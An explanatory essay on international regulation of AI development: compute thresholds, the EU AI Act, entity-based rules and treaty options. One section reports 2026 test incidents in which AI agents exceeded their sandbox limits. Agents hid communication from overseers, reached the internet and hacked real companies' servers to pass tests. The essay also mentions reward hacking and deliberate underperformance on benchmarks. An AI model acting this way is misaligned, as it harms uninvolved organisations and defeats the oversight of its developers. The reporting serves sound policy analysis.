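# Regulating the development of advanced AI: international rules on security, testing, warnings and training runs

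## What does it mean to regulate the development of AI rather than its use?

Governments that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence can regulate its use or its development. Use-based rules apply to particular uses, and examples include a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour or a duty on employers who sort job applications by machine. A development rule, or upstream control, applies to the building, securing or testing of a model, and it binds the developer whatever customers later do with the product. For example, a law that requires a company to guard its most capable model against thieves applies equally whether customers use the model to write advertisements or to design proteins.

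We can see where each kind of rule would apply by following one model through its life. Suppose a company sets out to build a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly at Chinese institutions, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Laws usually set a threshold so that companies can tell whether the rules cover them.

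### From chips to applications

The company first needs chips to provide the computing power, or "compute", for training. Developing a leading system from scratch takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A rule at this stage would govern who may buy the hardware, long before there is any model to inspect. Meanwhile, staff collect and clean the data, and they can already filter out private material or examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

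The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces a model from the data. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a law can set a compute threshold, a total number of FLOP above which its duties apply. The first part of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months. The company has to give any required notice of the run, or get any required approval, before the run starts. A duty to protect the weights begins once they are worth stealing, which may be well before the run ends.

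Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is not yet ready to sell. In post-training, developers train it further on smaller sets of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they don't. They may also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and the teacher can be a model whose weights its owner keeps secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The drafters of a rule on "training" therefore have to decide whether it covers only pre-training or post-training as well.

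A company's own staff often use a model before its public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already performs tasks and generates value. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did. Development and use can also overlap, as when Anthropic provisionally used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. Laws differ in how they treat internal deployment. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly mention internal use, whereas enforcement under a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would begin only with release outside the company. Pistillo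 considers it an open question how the European Union's AI Act treats internal deployment.

The company also tests the model, usually alternating between post-training and testing until it is satisfied. Safety evaluations assess what the model can do and where it is vulnerable. In red teaming, people look for weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it. Two kinds of rule depend on the results. One requires certain tests before release. The other uses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty when a model reaches it or when its developer expects it to. Anthropic, for instance, has set itself a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company (cited by Pistillo). Under an international rule, reaching such a threshold could oblige the developer to warn others.

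Then the company releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Sources define "release" differently. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a post from the research lab Answer.AI, uses the word only for handing over weights and code and calls everything else "deployment", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "release" for both forms of access. A treaty that required tests "before release" would need to define the term. A developer that starts with a closed model can publish its weights later but, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, cannot undo publication. Release is therefore the last point at which a rule can hold back an open-weight model.

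Finally, businesses build applications. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. Use-based rules begin at this stage. If a hospital, a bank and a police force all ran systems on the same weights, each would face duties suited to its own activity, and the developer of the underlying model might face none of them. The World Internet Conference counts as an "AI incident" any event in which the development, use or failure of a system leads to consequences such as injury or property loss, so accident reports could also come from earlier stages, although most people would expect them to come from this one.

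### Three control points

In *International law and advanced AI*, a July 2024 post for the Institute for Law & AI, Baker sorts possible international controls into three groups. States could control particular uses, following the model of the EU AI Act and arms control agreements. They could control the development of certain systems, regardless of how they are used. Or they could control industrial inputs, especially chips, which officials can count, track and withhold.

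Under development, Baker names these rules:

- security duties, so that model weights and other key components do not leak and neither harmful groups nor rival states can steal them
- testing before release against agreed safety metrics, with a model that fails staying unreleased until its developer can demonstrate that it is safe
- mandatory warnings when a model reaches a capability threshold or when a security incident occurs
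- advance notice to other states, or to a treaty body, before the training of an advanced system begins, which gives them time to meet and discuss precautions
- approval, under which training may not begin until the other states or the treaty body agree
- checks on whole jurisdictions, which look at whether a state complies with agreed standards of safety and oversight and do not examine each model or training run.

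None of the rules on the list depends on what the model is for, but they differ in timing and force. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* separates rules that apply before deployment from rules that apply before development. Testing would belong to the first group, and notice and approval to the second. A state that is notified of a training run can object to it, but can stop it only if the developer needs that state's approval. Baker gives no figures, saying only that the participants would have to agree on thresholds, since small systems are unlikely to pose significant risks, and might have to update those thresholds as the technology advances.

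Baker presents control of development as "complementary" to rules on use. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, likewise describe such regulation as part of a larger policy, because many harms of AI, such as algorithmic discrimination, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

Other writers treat the two approaches as rivals. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, Perault (2025) writes that the key question is "whether regulation should focus on AI development or AI use". Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), wanted governments to regulate applications "instead of" development. A commentary in Fortune (2026) leans the same way and compares AI with driving and medicine, where the law regulates consequential activities. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025)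 fits neither camp. It proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates insurers, so neither the model nor its use would determine whether the law applies.

### The EU AI Act, a law with both kinds of rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. Most of it concerns uses, which it divides into four tiers. The first consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or assessing visa applications. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on risk assessment, logging and human oversight before putting them on the market. The third tier requires disclosure, so a chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. All other uses are classed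 as minimal risk and carry no obligations. When the Commission drafted its proposal, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall in this last tier, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) instead covers providers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers intend to do with them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every such provider must produce technical documentation, information for the businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must also assess and reduce those risks, and a compute threshold helps to determine which models these are. Baker uses the Act as the standard example of a use-based law, a description that fits the tiers but leaves out this chapter.

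The two parts have progressed at different speeds. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and other Commission guidance.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules apply; enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models |
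| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | The Act reaches general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as employment and migration, apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, apply |

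The last two dates are later than originally planned. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending regulation, notes that all the rules were to apply by August 2027, but that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. As a result, at the end of 2026 the chapter on models is in force and the Commission can fine companies under it, but the obligations for high-risk uses will not apply for another year or more.

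### Treaties, voluntary commitments and laws that reach abroad

The AI Act binds companies, but it is not a treaty, and an international rule could take several legal forms. In a binding treaty, states make promises to one another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, prohibits the nuclear-weapon states that have joined it from transferring such weapons to anyone. Private companies build almost all of the most powerful AI models, so a treaty on development would need some way to bind them. Baker describes two. States could write the treaty's rules into domestic law, or the treaty could impose obligations on companies directly, which is less common in international law and would probably still leave enforcement mainly to states. Under the first approach, developers would have to obey national statutes, so existing statutes and bills give a fair idea of what a treaty could require.

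A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own if the company or government that made it changes its mind. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* says that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI. Companies make voluntary commitments too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but it helps companies meet their legal duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, and a company that declines to sign must still meet those duties by some other means.

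The third form is a national law with effects abroad, and an EU regulation works the same way here. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A Californian or Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has to follow European rules, even though its own government has not agreed to them. If the developer keeps its model and its outputs out of the EU, the Act does not apply to it. A treaty could still bind it if its own government had joined and had passed the laws to carry the treaty out.

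## Why regulate development when the harm comes from use?

Supporters of development rules give four reasons for regulating developers, even though model weights do nothing until somebody runs them. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, that a model can fail in a use the law permits, that rules on users do little against someone who has stolen the weights, and that some harm occurs before release. There was little evidence for the last reason until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

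### Too many uses to list

A use-based law has to say which uses it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating large developers as companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that lawmakers can do this well for frontier models. Most legislators are generalists with little time for AI, and future models may enable scientific, commercial and military activities that do not exist yet.

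Lawmakers can write broad categories instead, but these may cover far too much. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or services such as banking and healthcare. It also counted the small steps towards a decision as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a firm might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

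This argument is weaker than it seems, because a law can forbid a result without foreseeing every use that might lead to it. Fraud, for example, is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. Development rules also need a list, since developers have to test models for specific dangers, such as the ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. Still, a list of grave dangers is much shorter than a list of uses, and this matters more in a treaty than in a national law. Baker notes that states could add harmful uses to a treaty over time, but only if they could agree on each one.

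### Failures in a permitted use

Baker doubts a treaty limited to uses mainly because of the risk of accidents. Such a treaty could keep AI out of nuclear command systems or restrict its role in power grids, but it offers no protection if a system malfunctions in a permitted use or its operators lose control of it. Hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state falsehoods as facts, is an early and mild example of such a malfunction. It occurs despite developers' efforts to prevent it and is not confined to any one application.

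Users may also be unable to detect a fault in the model. A tendency to deceive people, for example, would probably arise during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the businesses using the model could detect it or deal with it. It also makes little sense to put the legal duty on users when the danger is that a system will defraud or blackmail them.

A use-based law can help prevent accidents. The EU's requirements for high-risk uses, for example, make a supplier think about failures before putting a system on the market. However, a supplier that rents access to another company's model cannot retrain it and may not know how the developer trained it. A use-based law therefore leaves no one responsible for faults that only the developer can find or repair, unless it also places duties on the developer.

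### Weights outside the developer's control

Use-based rules work best when the authorities can find the user and the provider can cut that user off. Neither is likely when a criminal group or a foreign government runs a stolen copy on its own machines. The Centre for Future Generations adds that laboratories may hold dangerous models they never intend to release. They might build one deliberately to study safety methods, much as some biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, or they might discover the danger only in their own tests. Thieves can take the model in either case. The Centre cites Meta's LLaMA as an example of weights leaking by accident. Developers who publish open-weight models deliberately give strangers the same power.

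The law still forbids crimes committed with stolen weights, so the problem is enforcement. That is a good reason to make developers guard their weights, but it doesn't directly support the heavier development rules. A country could require strong security at every frontier developer without requiring any of them to give notice of a training run or wait for approval.

### Harm before release: the 2026 test incidents

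Developers test whether their models can hack by giving them hacking tasks in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that apply to customers, to see what the model itself can do. In a common exercise called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The most extensive of the 2026 break-ins hit Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company did not intend to release. Many copies of the model were working as agents on separate tasks. The agents found ways to leave one another messages inside OpenAI's infrastructure and to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for ways to pass the test.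 OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still assessing the damage, reports no evidence of tampering with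 public models or datasets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. These accounts come from the companies, since the outside inquiry did not examine how far the break-in went.

OpenAI had several chances to stop it. Axios reports that an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call then let the test continue. OpenAI repaired the affected system in early July and restarted its evaluations, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent received a high reward for exploiting a security flaw to copy the program it was meant to recreate.

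Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by then had noticed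 anything. In August, Anthropic found another case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in how the tests were set up and not in the models' dispositions. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue the task, and had persisted when doing so could cause harm. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

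Less is known about the other two developers, Meta and Google. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective after investigating. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose such a lapse. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. They reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Irregular, the firm running Google's test, was also involved in similar incidents at the other three developers.

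The incidents show that an unreleased model can harm people who have never used it, though the known harm is modest: stolen data and credentials, some deleted records and the cost of cleaning up. Critics could also argue that running a hacking test is a use of AI, and that a law could regulate it as one. But such a law would apply to developers and the firms that test for them, before any customer had used the model, so in practice it would regulate development.

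The safety testing that supporters want to make compulsory carries risks of its own, even when a government runs it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A duty to test hacking ability should therefore come with a duty to contain the test. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), in a letter about Meta's case, calls for American federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure together.

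### Does the EU AI Act cover such tests?

The question is unsettled in European law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption means the Act does not cover the tests.

The same paragraph says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models entered real companies' servers, which is an argument for applying that exclusion, but a sealed test that leaks by accident does not fit the Act's definition well. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether the system meets the law's requirements. The exemption is also worded to end once a model is on the market, so whether it applies could depend on whether the model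 was a research model kept in-house or a product already on sale.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. If the Commission does, it will probably have to choose between these readings. Treaty drafters could avoid the dispute by stating whether the treaty's duties cover tests on unreleased models and who is responsible when an outside firm runs those tests.

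### The critics' case, and replies to it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. A request to a chatbot for a persuasive email may look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so no amount of work on the model will reliably separate the two. On this view, defences belong where the harm would occur, for example in email filters. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this and write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

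The Anthropic incidents are a rough test of the claim, and they support it only in part. The surroundings clearly mattered. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, and that the filters shipped with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main incidents. But the company also put several models through the same replica of a misconfigured test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the setting was the same, the difference must have come from the models, although Anthropic is cautious about how far behaviour in a replica predicts behaviour outside it. The objection is therefore a good argument against any rule that would certify a model as safe for all purposes,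 but a much weaker one against a duty to look for dangerous tendencies and report them.

Another objection is that development rules would burden research and protect large firms from competition. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compared AI in 2024 with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wanted the law to regulate these applications because the motor's maker cannot control them all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that campaigns for regulation based on fears of catastrophe could leave a few companies in control of AI. Perault takes a similar position in his essay for a16z, which invests in start-ups that would have to comply.

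Supporters of development rules can reply that rules on use may cost more in total because they cover many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that develop frontier systems, whereas HB 1709 would have reached businesses throughout the Texas economy. They worry that some of those businesses would have given up on AI. The bill never became law, so its actual costs are unknown. A high threshold for development rules spares small companies at first, which answers part of LeCun's worry. But it doesn't help a challenger that grows past the threshold and must then wait for approval its established rivals already have, or a start-up that depends on other people's open-weight models. Requiring approval is therefore more likely to entrench established companies than requiring developers to secure weights or report incidents.

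Critics also point out that harmful uses are often already illegal. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves give the examples of identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Existing law also applies to laboratories to some extent. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

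Laws against harmful use mostly apply after the damage is done, and they depend on finding a culprit. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target. For minor harms, it may be enough to sort out liability afterwards. If a future model could cause deaths on a large scale, a conviction or damages award would come too late to help the victims, so the case for requiring precautions in advance is stronger.

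### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules miss the distinctive dangers of frontier AI, and that model-based rules depend on technical definitions that soon go out of date. Their sample wording instead covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

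Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers resemble banks and insurers more than drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. But a financial service can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, so American law supervises many financial firms as institutions. Similarly, an AI company might fail to vet its staff, or let a rival state steal the secret of a new training method. A rule about models could miss both failures, because neither is a feature of any model.

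The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models, so lawmakers who require a report on every new model must decide how much change makes a model new. Under the entity-based approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, with an extra report before any particularly risky step. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. Their examples include disclosure, a chief risk officer who answers to the board and, at the strictest, continuous inspection like that at nuclear plants.

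The OpenAI case supports the point about organisations. OpenAI admits that the people who led its response to a security incident opened on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board, although an internal team had seen signs of it in May. A supervisor examining how the company handles alarms might have found that breakdown in communication, which a test of the model would not have revealed.

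A company could try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They would still want special rules for the largest companies if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller developers, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

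The proposal is for American law, and its spending test would be harder to apply in a treaty. A government can demand the accounts of a company on its own territory, but not easily those of a foreign military programme, and $1 billion buys different amounts of research in different countries. A treaty might work better if it kept the proposal's requirements for developers but used a different test for which developers it covers.

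### What rules on use do well

Baker regards simplicity as the main benefit of rules on use. If states agree that a use is too dangerous, they can ban it without agreeing on how to measure a model or where the frontier lies. The ban then applies equally to large models, small models and open-weight models that have circulated for years. Rules on use can also be tailored to the setting. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize HB 1709 but accept that impact assessments may be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer uses it to decide on health claims.

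The United States and China reached an understanding of this kind in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week, but Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. This was easier to agree on than a development rule would have been, because neither government had to open a laboratory to the other or slow down a training run.

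However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of major operations, which would leave out many decisions. "Involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button when a machine recommends one. Even a strict version of the rule would leave Baker's problem of the permitted use, since an officer could follow it and still approve a strike based on a faulty AI warning.

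## Which models and developers should the rules cover?

Unlike bans on particular uses, rules on development can't sensibly apply to every model. Students, hobbyists and small companies train models all the time, and hardly any of these models could cause serious harm. A university that had to protect its weights from foreign spies before it could train a model to sort pictures of galaxies would probably abandon the project. Drafters therefore need a threshold, which they can base on the computation used in training, what the model can do, or the size or spending of the company that builds it.

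### Measuring a training run

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer carries out per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

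Suppose a company trains a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 2 × 10¹³ tokens (20 trillion). At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws and bills. The EU Act would require the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, but California's SB 53 would not cover the model. To cross the American threshold, the company would need about eight times as much compute, which it could use by nearly tripling both the parameters and the tokens.

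The formula is approximate. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and N then counts only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out most reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text for training, so a law has to specify whether that computation counts.

Compute is a practical basis for rules because the developer chooses N and D before the run starts. Both the company and the regulator can therefore tell in advance whether a rule applies, which is essential for any duty to give notice.

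The table shows which models and developers the rules cover in several American states and the EU. It relies mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the states' definitions with a draft federal bill.

| Law or bill | Compute test | Size or spending test |
|---|---|---|
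| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties; 10²⁵ for the heaviest | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue of $500 million, for "large" developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | A revenue test, for "large" developers |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶, or 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model already covered | Compute costs of $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
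| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | None | $5 million of compute on the model, and $100 million on all models in 12 months |

All three state laws in the second and third rows have passed; *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) confirms this for Illinois. According to CSIS, SB 53 covers only developers that meet the $500 million revenue test. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the states use revenue only to define a "large" developer, so a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has some duties.

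A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many more models than one of 10²⁶. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The real totals may be higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

The same choice has come up again in Congress. The investor David Sacks, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), says a draft bill written by Anthropic would set the line at 10²⁵ and eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. This is a critic's description of the draft, but his prediction about a 10²⁵ line is plausible if the line stays fixed, because training budgets keep growing.

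### Measuring capability

A capability threshold targets the danger most directly. If lawmakers are worried about biological weapons, they can cover any model that gives real help in making them, however little computation was used to train it.

Nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold until somebody tests it, so the law still needs another way to decide who must test. Test results also arrive after some or all of the training, which is too late for advance notice unless the developer can forecast them.

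There is also no single scale of ability on which to draw a line. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a general index of capability, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Thresholds for hacking and biology could therefore cover different models. Developers can also train a model to do well on known benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. If high scores bring legal duties, developers can train it to do badly on them instead.

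The EU supplements its compute threshold with judgements about individual models. Its AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the heaviest duties then apply. Regulators therefore don't have to test every small model, but can still act when they learn of a dangerous one.

### Measuring the developer

The most elaborate size test is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026. It sets up three tiers:

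- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A *large frontier developer* also had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large frontier developer* had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. For example, all frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only very large ones must hire a licensed outside assessor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an updated version in November, so the final figures may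 differ.

The tiers partly address the complaint that development rules crush small companies. A start-up that carries out one very large training run would have to publish some information about its model and report incidents, but it wouldn't have to pay for outside assessors, as OpenAI or Google would.

However, a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could spend $20 billion on training and stay in the lowest tier, because its revenue would be below $50 million. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted such a laboratory completely, since it counted only developers with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers. This gap would be much more serious in a treaty, because a military programme has no revenue. Spending alone would be a better test than revenue, and compute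 would be better still, because a chip does the same number of operations whoever owns it.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better algorithms and data. A computation threshold that was right when lawmakers set it will therefore become outdated, and the faster this progress is, the sooner that will happen.

Estimates of that speed vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says his guess might change from day to day. An older estimate of 2.83-fold a year, from a 2024 study that Ho led, is based on pre-training and misses gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual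 models and finds yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure partly on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is a cautious assumption, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After about two years, a developer could use a tenth of the computation to build a model as dangerous as the one the lawmakers had in mind, and a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover it. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ after t years. The table also applies this formula to Ho's guess and the two ends of his interval.

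| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

These rates may overstate what a developer with a small budget gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as runs get larger. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred million times below the American threshold, so they are weak evidence about runs as large as those the laws cover.

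According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ operations. If that growth continues for two years, the largest runs will be 25 times larger. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then cover many models well behind the leading ones, while missing models trained with less compute that could do what today's leading models can do.

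Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Lawmakers should raise it as budgets grow if they want to regulate only the few leading companies, and lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger. Much of the argument about updating thresholds comes from confusing these two aims.

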